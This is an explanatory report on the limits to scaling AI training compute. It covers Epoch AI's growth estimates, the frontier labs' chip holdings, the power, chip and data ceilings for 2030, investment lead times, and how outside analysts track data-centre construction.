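# Is scaling up AI compute harder than commonly assumed? Data-centre constraints, costs and the limits of the scaling hypothesis

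## What scaling compute means and what is commonly assumed about it

Scaling compute means using more computation to make AI models more capable. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which computers adjust step by step until the model predicts its training data well. This takes more arithmetic when the model or the dataset is larger. Since about 2020, a handful of companies known as the frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) have multiplied the amount of arithmetic they use almost every year, and many forecasts of AI progress assume that they will keep doing so. Whether they can depends on chip factories, power supply and borrowing as much as on computer science.

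### Units and the basic sum

Compute is the amount of calculation that someone uses or has available. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The size of a computing job is the total number of FLOP it takes, and a chip's speed is the number it does each second, written FLOP/s.

Training compute is the total FLOP that goes into training one model. It is a product of four quantities:

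training compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × running time × share of peak speed achieved

Suppose a lab runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster would do 7.8×10^26 FLOP if every chip ran at peak speed throughout. Real clusters fall well short of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and some break down. At 40% of peak, the run uses about 3×10^26 FLOP.

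The 10^15 in that sum is roughly the speed of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, when it works with 16-bit numbers. With coarser 8-bit numbers the same chip does 1,979 trillion operations a second, about twice as many, so a FLOP total can shift by a factor of two on precision alone. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps the main public databases on AI compute, uses the 8-bit speed to define the H100-equivalent in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A chip with 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit speed counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon can be added together. But the unit is based on chips' listed specifications and can miss real gains. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

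A lab's compute stock is all the working chips it has at a given date. The lab divides them between R&D compute (experiments and training) and inference (running finished models to answer users' requests). *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Most of its R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A lab can therefore have far more compute than its largest training run uses. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta data centre alone could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month by December 2025.

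The same calculation can be applied to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, its largest run so far, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwells, according to a public post by Nvidia's chief executive, covered in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Epoch AI rates each of these at about 2.5 H100s. Assuming the same 90 days and the same 40%, the total would be about 8×10^26 FLOP. Only the number and type of chips come from the companies, so the true figure could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

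### Four- to fivefold a year

The usual estimate is that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI proposed this figure in 2024, after fitting exponential curves to models released between 2010 and May of that year. The rate depends on which models are included. Across all notable models, compute grew 4.1-fold a year. For the ten largest models at any given time, it grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period but 4.2-fold after 2018. The post-2018 figure excludes two DeepMind game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers it to 3.3. Compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year from mid-2020.

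As a check, Epoch AI extended the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release in March 2023. Fourfold annual growth predicts 1×10^25 FLOP and fivefold growth 3×10^25, while GPT-4's actual training compute is estimated at 2×10^25. The test is weakened by the fact that GPT-4 was among the data used to estimate the growth rates. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI got annual growth rates between 3.2 and 6.9 times, which would have predicted between about 8×10^24 and 7×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.

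Epoch AI has since extended its model-by-model list to September 2025. Some landmarks from it:

| Model | Lab | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.9×10^21 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1×10^23 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1×10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1×10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0×10^26 |

Training compute rose about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4 in a little over five years, or 4.2-fold a year. Good estimates are scarce for the leading closed models released since then. A model on this trend in September 2026 would have needed nearly 3×10^27 FLOP, which would take 100,000 Blackwell chips most of a year at 40% of peak. GPT-6 Astra is therefore probably below the trend, although another lab may have done a larger run without publishing its size.

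Epoch AI concluded in a 2024 study of physical bottlenecks that training runs of 2×10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from Grok 4 would reach that size during 2029. Together, these figures express the common assumption in numbers. Such a run would use roughly 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. By the identity, a nine-month run of that size at 40% of peak performance would need about 21 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025.

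Recent forecasts still make this assumption. In the middle scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, leading to a single $200 billion cluster by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also considers continued exponential growth to 2030 likely, but lists investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the credible reasons the trend could break.

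### Where the growth came from

The identity has four terms, and Epoch AI measured how much each contributed from 2018 on. The number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. In logarithms, which is the fair way to divide up a product, that is about 40% from more chips, a third from longer runs and the rest from faster chips. The share of peak speed achieved improved by perhaps 10% a year, on data from only 22 models. (The three main rates multiply to about 3.6, short of the 4.2 measured directly, because not every model has data for every term. For models with all three, the product is 4.3.)

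This breakdown matters for a forecast because training runs can't keep getting longer. A lab that starts a very long run locks in its methods and chips, while a rival that starts later gets better ones. Epoch AI put the longest sensible run at about nine months, assuming that each year methods improve threefold and chips' compute per dollar grows 1.35-fold. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

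Without increases in run length, 4.2-fold growth falls to between 2.7-fold and 3-fold. To keep the old pace, labs would have to triple the number of chips in their largest run every year, instead of increasing it by about 70% as they did in the past. They could build clusters faster or spread one run across several sites, but either option would put more pressure on construction and chip supply.

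### OpenAI's capacity, and everyone else's

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its own total capacity over several years. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives 0.2 gigawatts (GW) for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. The size of a large data centre is usually measured by its electric power, and one gigawatt is a billion watts. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was arguing that revenue had grown in step with compute, so the company had some interest in showing rapid growth.

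OpenAI's power figures are still reasonably reliable. Epoch AI converted them into chips, using Nvidia's sales mix and the power draw of each model, and got about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 390,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Computing power quadrupled each year while electric power tripled, because newer chips do more per watt. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million for 2025. The main doubt is whether OpenAI counted power only for its computing equipment, which Epoch AI thinks much more likely, or for the whole building, including cooling. If it counted the whole building, the 2025 figure drops to just over a million.

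The 1.9 GW is still the latest total of its kind, and the later figures are forecasts, contracts or targets. Outside analysts expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 was "low double-digit" gigawatts. The 10 GW in The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* is capacity that OpenAI has secured in the United States, including 3 GW contracted in the previous 90 days, and much of it is not yet running. Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* describes a company memo that sets a target of 30 GW by 2030.

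Meeting that target means growing from 1.9 to 30 GW in five years, or about 1.7-fold a year. If chips keep improving per watt as they did in OpenAI's fleet from 2023 to 2025, computing power would grow about 2.3-fold a year. So even a plan that OpenAI wrote to impress implies only about half the yearly growth rate commonly assumed. The largest training run can outgrow the fleet by taking a bigger share of it, but only for a while.

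Epoch AI's estimates for all five labs at the end of 2025 are much less certain than the OpenAI series alone:

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

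The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Anthropic's compute spending has recently grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The five labs together probably had less than half of the world's working AI chips. Labs could therefore grow by taking a larger share, which helps to explain how OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in a year when the world's stock only tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs start with 20% of the total. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, they hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on they can grow only as fast as the world makes and installs chips. The computing power of newly sold chips has been rising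 about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### Two versions of the scaling hypothesis

Growth in compute matters only if more compute makes models better. The claim that it does is called the scaling hypothesis, but people use the phrase for two different claims. The strong version is that making the model, the data and the compute larger for a method that already works is enough to produce ever more general ability, without any new ideas. The weak version is that scale is the most reliable input. New methods matter too, but a lab can't schedule their discovery, whereas it can buy more compute and expect some improvement.

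Epoch AI's position is close to the weak version. In its 2024 analysis, it called compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have" and attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale. That estimate leaves about a third to other factors, which is a large share if scale alone is supposed to be enough.

GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with the strong version. It probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it, yet it was better at many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the further training that a model gets after it has learned to predict text (pre-training). Until 2024, labs typically spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New techniques for teaching models to reason then made post-training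 so productive that a lab could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

But OpenAI's R&D compute spending still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so finding and tuning the new methods probably took more compute than the smaller final run saved. Epoch AI predicted in the same piece that GPT-6 would go back to a larger run, and a year later it did. The weak version fits this episode easily, perhaps too easily, because its defenders can credit almost any new method to the experiments that found it.

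A forecast of how much a compute slowdown would slow AI progress depends on which of the two versions it assumes. Under the strong version, progress slows about as much as compute does. Under the weak version, better methods can make up for part of the slowdown, and how much they can make up depends on how much compute it takes to find them.

### Can it grow, will anyone pay, does it still work

People who argue about the limits of scaling often mean different things. One question is whether chipmakers, utilities and builders can physically supply the compute. Epoch AI's figure of 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030 addresses only that question, as the institute noted, and it said the outcome depends on whether developers will invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

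Scaling compute also requires financing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's building programme as a test case and judges that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Whether the spending produces enough return is a separate question. Many saw GPT-4.5 as a disappointment when it came out in early 2025, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that it fed doubts inside AI companies about scaling itself, rather than about the supply of chips or money.

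The answers affect one another. In the conservative scenario of Epoch AI's 2025 projections, labs finish the clusters already under construction, progress disappoints, and spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion, although a bigger one would be physically possible. The influence also runs the other way. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026. Once the leading labs can no longer take a larger share of that spending from others, fourfold growth would require the total to more than double every year, which Epoch AI considers possible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

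## Projections of how large training runs can get by 2030

The figure of 2×10^29 FLOP for 2030 comes from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in August 2024. The study estimates how much of each scarce input one company could get by the end of the decade and how large a training run that amount would allow, rather than just extending the growth curve. The input that allows the smallest run sets the overall limit.

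### Turning gigawatts and chips into FLOP

Data centres in the United States had a power capacity of roughly 40 GW in 2024. Utilities and analysts expected that to grow by 10–30% a year, and at 15% it would reach about 90 GW in 2030. Ordinary uses such as websites and cloud storage would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company would hold a third of the AI capacity and could put 80% of its share into one training run, which would give that run about 8 GW.

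An H100 needs about 1,700 watts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, so 8 GW would run 4.7 million of them. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much per watt by 2030, which would make 8 GW enough for the equivalent of about 19 million H100s. Running for six months at 40% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed of 2×10^15 FLOP/s, they would perform about 2.4×10^29 FLOP, close to the headline figure.

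These inputs are uncertain, so the researchers gave each one a low, a middle and a high value, drew from the resulting distributions many times, and reported the middle 80% of the results. They also linked some inputs so that, for example, draws with fast growth in chip production usually had fast growth in power too. This raises the combined estimate, because independent draws would make it more likely that at least one input was unfavourable.

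The chip ceiling uses the same 26% share and assumes that production of AI chips grows by 30–100% a year, in line with plans to expand high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins a processor to its memory), and that each year's chips are 44% faster. For data, the study counted text, images and video in tokens, the word-sized pieces that a model reads. A standard rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, and training takes about 6 FLOP per token per parameter, so a dataset of D tokens supports 0.3×D² FLOP of training compute. Because D is squared, a fifty-fold uncertainty about data becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about compute. The last ceiling is latency. A model has to process its data in successive batches, and the time signals take to travel between chips sets a minimum time for each batch.

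| Constraint | Supply for one run in 2030 (80% range) | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 1×10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power, several linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | Minimum time per batch | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 |

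Power is the first constraint on the size of training runs, followed by chips. Epoch AI thought power might still be easier to expand, because the United States had added a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010, whereas most chip packaging capacity was already going to AI.

The power range appears to leave less room for growth when measured from today's runs. Grok 4 used about 5×10^26 FLOP in July 2025. Reaching 2×10^28 by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 2-fold a year from there, while 2×10^29 would take 3-fold and 2×10^30 would take 4.6-fold. Training runs could therefore reach the central estimate of 2×10^29 even if growth slowed markedly. The study assumed six years of fourfold annual growth from a largest run of 5×10^25 FLOP, and the largest runs have since exceeded that projection.

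Epoch AI's supply estimates were mostly conservative, as it said. It limited power supply to what utilities and analysts already forecast, and it left out synthetic data, the training data generated by AI models. It also doubted that a single site or local grid could supply more than 10 GW to a training run. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a campus planned for 10 GW (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The chip assumptions have also held up. Annual growth of 30–100% in production and 44% in chip speed implies that the computing power of new chips rises 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The actual figure since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

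The 26% share is much harder to defend as a forecast. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trained on roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, about 1.6% of the 16 million probably in operation at the end of 2025. If runs stayed at 2.5%, the middle estimate of the chip ceiling would fall from 9×10^29 to about 9×10^28 FLOP.

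### Extending the trend

Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, assumes that growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. On that basis, it projects that training the largest models of 2030 will take 10^29 FLOP and a cluster costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI describes 10^29 FLOP as 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025, although it is only about 200 times that of Grok 4.

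The projection is best supported up to 2028, because companies' spending plans already matched the trend until then. Beyond that, it depends on AI companies' revenue continuing to grow two- to threefold a year, and on investors continuing to believe in that growth. In a November 2026 update, Epoch AI (2026) maintained its view, writing that the trends behind the growth of training compute "appear set to continue through 2030".

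*Scaling Intelligence*, a report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, estimates how much power such runs would need. It divides the growth in training compute by the gains from more efficient chips and longer runs, both of which reduce the power required. If, each year, compute grows 4.5-fold, chips do 40% more computation per watt and runs get 15% longer, power has to grow by 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8-fold. Epoch AI and EPRI gave a range of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, with the historical rate at the low end. This would take the largest runs from just over 100 megawatts to 4–16 gigawatts by 2030.

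The 2024 study projected that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need about 6 GW. It extrapolated from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW for 72 days, and assumed that runs would last three times as long by 2030. If runs still lasted 72 days, this one would need 17 GW. Much of the gap between the low and high power estimates therefore depends on how long labs will let a run last.

These are estimates of demand, and Epoch AI and EPRI did not model whether utilities could meet it. The 2024 supply range of 2–45 GW covers all of the estimated demand, but the central supply estimate of 8 GW covers only the lower part. Estimates of supply have since risen. The 2024 study allowed 30 GW for all AI in the United States in 2030, whereas Epoch AI and EPRI consider more than 50 GW plausible, and 26% of that would be 13 GW. The largest sites have so far grown at about the required pace. According to Epoch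 AI's *AI energy use*, the record for a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year.

### Each tenfold takes longer to build

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a September 2025 post for Epoch AI that growth in training compute would slow well before it reached a physical ceiling. Under one economic model of AI, the world should already be investing $25 trillion in it. They regard that result as dubious, and argue that nobody will commit such sums while the returns are so uncertain. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors will pay for one step, wait for the product to earn money, and then decide on the next. Each step takes longer than the last, because at larger scales labs can no longer simply rent or buy what they need.

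| What the lab has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

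Across the table, investment rises about 10,000-fold and lead time by four to five years, which gives the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in investment adds one year of lead time. Edelman and Ho applied this rule to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, they expect one around 2035.

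If lead times grow by one year for each tenfold increase in investment, a $1 trillion cluster is delayed by five years only if the delays accumulate. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold steps, so lead times would end up 1.8 years longer than at the start. If that were the whole delay, the cluster would arrive around 2032. But each 2.2-fold round of investment adds about 0.34 years to the lead time, so five successive rounds would take 0.34, 0.68, 1.03, 1.37 and 1.71 years longer than they used to, a total of 5.1 years. This sum assumes that each round waits for the previous one to finish, and companies don't always wait. OpenAI, for example, signed its lease for 10 GW a month before it released GPT-6 Astra.

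The size of the extra wait is also uncertain. Later in the same post, Edelman and Ho say that lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, which suggests they were assuming eight months rather than twelve. The accumulated delay is 3.4 years at eight months per tenfold increase and 1.7 years at four. They also mention ways to shorten the wait: xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and better benchmarks might show investors what a model is worth before customers do.

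Spending has since grown faster than the 2.2-fold annual rate they started from. OpenAI's cloud bill was about $16 billion in 2025, and 2.2-fold growth would have raised it to about $35 billion in 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, testified in May 2026 that it would be $50 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and at nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Lead times should have risen from about six months to two or three years as spending passed through those levels, but Anthropic's spending grew without a visible pause.

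Plans for the rest of the decade fit the lead-time model better. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a presentation OpenAI prepared in July 2026 put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. If $50 billion of that falls in 2026, spending must grow about 1.6-fold a year afterwards, compared with 1.5-fold on Edelman and Ho's delayed path, which rises from $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035. With chips that deliver about 1.35 times more compute per dollar each year, OpenAI's plan would raise its computing power about 2.2-fold a year, close to what its 30 GW target implies. However, the plan is not a stable guide. It was $600 billion in February, and Stan notes that the July figure may cover more than February's.

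### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Anthropic avoided delays from longer lead times mainly by renting compute. Cloud companies had started building years earlier, and a lab can get capacity sooner by outbidding their other customers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, without having to build anything. A lab can avoid lead times this way for as long as other companies' chips are available.

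In Josh You's illustration for Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share after t years is 20% × (4/3)^t, which doubles every 2.4 years. They could keep growing faster than the world total for at most 5.6 years, when their share would reach 100%. If the starting point is the end of 2025, that would happen in mid-2031.

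The threefold figure for the world may be too high. Global compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Capacity also can't keep growing threefold a year for long if sales of new compute rise only 2.5-fold a year. If global capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the two labs' share doubles every 1.6 years and reaches 100% in autumn 2029.

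The leading labs are competing for the same chips. Median estimates of the five largest labs' compute at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. If all five grew fourfold a year, they would use up the world's supply by spring 2029 if that supply grew threefold a year, and by early 2028 if it grew 2.6-fold. In practice they would run out of room to grow earlier, because long-term contracts tie up much of the capacity and Google and Meta need many of their chips for their other businesses.

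After that, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as the total supply of AI compute, about 2.5- to 3-fold a year on recent figures. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stall at this point. Chips bought in earlier years keep working, so total compute keeps rising for years even if annual spending stays flat.

Training runs have some extra room to grow because a lab can give them a larger share of its chips. In 2025 a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's capacity and OpenAI had 10–15%, so a run of that size would have occupied about a fifth of OpenAI's compute. That share could grow fourfold before reaching the 80% that the 2024 study allows, which would take 1.7 years if runs grow fivefold a year and OpenAI's total compute grows 2.2-fold. Edelman and Ho likewise expected training compute to keep its pace for another one to two years after September 2025. But OpenAI has not used this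 room so far. The chips that trained GPT-6 Astra made up about 14% of the company's compute at the end of 2025.

### How long a run is worth running

Run length is limited because a lab that wants the best possible model by a fixed date has to start a T-year run T years earlier, with the methods and chips of that time. If methods improve threefold a year and chips' compute per dollar grows 1.35-fold, starting a year earlier divides the run's effective compute per day by 3 × 1.35 = 4.05. The run's total effective compute is then proportional to T × 4.05^(−T), which is largest at T = 1/ln(4.05) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is the median in Epoch AI's estimate, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

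Effective compute changes little near the optimal run length. A three-month run gets about two-thirds of the maximum, and a two-month run gets half. Faster research would shorten the optimum. If methods improved sixfold a year, perhaps because AI was doing much of the work, it would drop to about 5.7 months. Shorter runs also deliver a product sooner and leave time to correct mistakes, so labs have good reason to stop well before the optimum. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training had settled at around two months, so longer runs may already have stopped contributing to the growth of training compute, well before the estimated date of May 2027.

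If training runs stop getting longer, the effect on compute growth depends on the period used to estimate it. Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown more slowly since 2020, by about 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of recent growth. Without longer runs, compute would grow 2.7- to 3-fold a year. Starting from Grok 4, that pace leads to between 1×10^29 and 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, compared with about 1.2×10^30 at the trend rate of 4.2-fold a year. Runs would reach 2×10^29 FLOP one to two years later than on the trend.

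Labs could make up the difference with more chips, and OpenAI's plans suggested it would. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, compares the 24,000 or so A100 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwells due at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The Abilene cluster would be about 160 times as fast, which is growth of 3.55-fold a year over four years. But GPT-6 Astra used about 100,000 Blackwells. Its cluster was about 35 times as fast as GPT-4's, or growth of 2.4-fold a year, the same as the historical contribution of more and faster chips. OpenAI has said only that it used more than 100,000 chips, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

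### What labs choose to build

All four ceilings in the 2024 study describe what a determined company could do, and leave open whether any company would pay for it. Epoch AI offered a rough argument that the spending could be worthwhile. If full automation would make people enormously richer, and they discount the future at 2% a year, they should be willing to give up about 26% of their consumption every year, or $4.7 trillion in the United States, to have it in 20 years instead of 30. Epoch AI called these assumptions aggressive. This figure also measures the value to society as a whole, while a lab's investors care about what the lab itself can charge for.

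As a more practical test, the study suggested that investors might be convinced if models like GPT-5 earned over $20 billion within a year of release. In a July presentation, OpenAI put its 2026 revenue at roughly $36 billion, according to Stan, so the industry has probably passed this test, although some of that revenue came from older models. OpenAI also raised its spending plans, but not to the level needed for fourfold growth.

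A lab or a government could also choose to slow down for reasons other than money. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, treats limits on compute, or on using AI to automate AI research, as the most representative proposals for deliberately pacing AI development in the United States. Such limits would make the largest run smaller without changing any of the ceilings in the table.

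Greater willingness to spend could also raise some limits, especially the limit on power. The 2024 study counted only the growth in power supply that utilities and analysts already expected. It also estimated that building gas plants for a large cluster would add about 20% to the cost of its chips at 2024 prices, and about 40% by 2030, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more efficient. A company that paid for new power stations could go well beyond 8 GW if it planned three to five years ahead. For a run in 2030, it would have to decide by 2027.

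## Construction records: data-centre sites and electric power

Before a company can use a planned gigawatt of data-centre capacity, builders have to clear land, connect a power source and install cooling. Sites that large are hard to hide, so outsiders can follow the work month by month and compare it with what the company promised.

### How outsiders measure the buildout

The best-documented public method for estimating a data centre's power capacity is in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Researchers find a site through announcements, news reports or permit records, buy high-resolution satellite images of it, and count the cooling units outside the buildings. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling plant shows roughly how much power the chips can draw. For a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, the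 estimate was 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document.

Dividing by a small overhead gives the site's IT power, the supply available to servers and network equipment. Company announcements often quote facility power instead, which includes cooling and other losses and is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times as large. A "gigawatt campus" may therefore have only 700 to 830 MW for computing.

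Epoch AI expects four out of five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its researchers once estimated 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside. Images also can't show who uses the chips or what type they are. Unless a company discloses the type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was buying a quarter earlier.

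Permits show plans further ahead. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the application lists their number and size, often with blueprints. But companies change their plans after filing, some local governments publish nothing online, and the largest sites increasingly install less backup capacity than their peak load. Where several kinds of evidence exist, analysts can check them against one another. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building.

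Requests for grid connections are the least reliable evidence. Developers often pursue several sites at once to see which gets power and permits fastest, so one real project can produce several requests. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, over 87% of them data centres, although statewide demand has never gone much above 85 GW. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, classed 311 GW of this as phantom demand. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own data-centre tracker.

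No tracker covers every data centre. Epoch AI's database includes 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30–79%). Most of the missing sites are smaller ones, so its figures for the largest sites are more reliable than any total. Analysts at Cleanview (2026), which tracks American data centres of all kinds, check new satellite images of every campus each month and record when foundations and steel appear. These records show which projects developers have started, but not how soon they will finish.

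### From empty land to a gigawatt

Data-centre developers need land that can realistically get power, usually through a connection to the local grid. New lines and substations are slow to build, so in several metropolitan areas the wait for a connection is longer than the period most forecasts of AI progress cover. Companies have found ways around the wait. Meta is paying the utility Entergy to build and run a dedicated power plant, other firms buy land that already has a connection, and many developers now generate electricity on site.

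On-site generation usually uses natural gas, either burned in turbines or converted to electricity without combustion in fuel cells. Developers avoid waiting for a grid connection but have to wait for equipment, a pipeline and an air permit. Only 3% of the data centres due in 2026 planned to rely on on-site generation alone, according to Latitude Media (2026). But the largest projects use it heavily. Sites with on-site or mixed supply make up fewer than 10% of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity, according to *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026).

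The power then passes through transformers, which lower its voltage, and switchgear, which controls it and cuts it off when there is a fault. Builders put up the shell while they wait for this equipment, then install cooling, racks and network cables. The waits in the table come mainly from Knuhtsen and colleagues. The construction figure comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a market-intelligence firm. The transformer and switchgear figures come from Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a company blog post and the weakest of these sources.

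| Step | Typical wait in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Land purchase to delivery, whole project | Can exceed 4 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Grid connection | 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Gas turbines | Several years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Large transformers | 128–144 weeks | Introl |
| Switchgear | 45–80 weeks | Introl |
| Construction | 12–18 months | Sightline Climate |
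| Finished roof to first operation | About 150 days | Epoch AI |

Several large equipment makers, including GE Vernova and Hitachi Energy, have sold out their main product lines for the next three to four years. Buyers pay 10–15% up front to hold a place in the queue for on-site generators. Adding capacity with a new factory takes two to three years, and the one Hitachi announced in September 2025 will not open until 2028.

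Labour is also scarce. Introl puts the construction industry's shortage at 439,000 workers, and companies building in Abilene have paid inflated wages and housed workers on site. Factory-made modules reduce the work on site, but they can't prevent every delay. In New Jersey, a developer building for the cloud company Nebius promised its first 50 MW in four months. Satellite images showed the shell going up remarkably fast, but the cooling units arrived late. The building took 10 or 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very quick.

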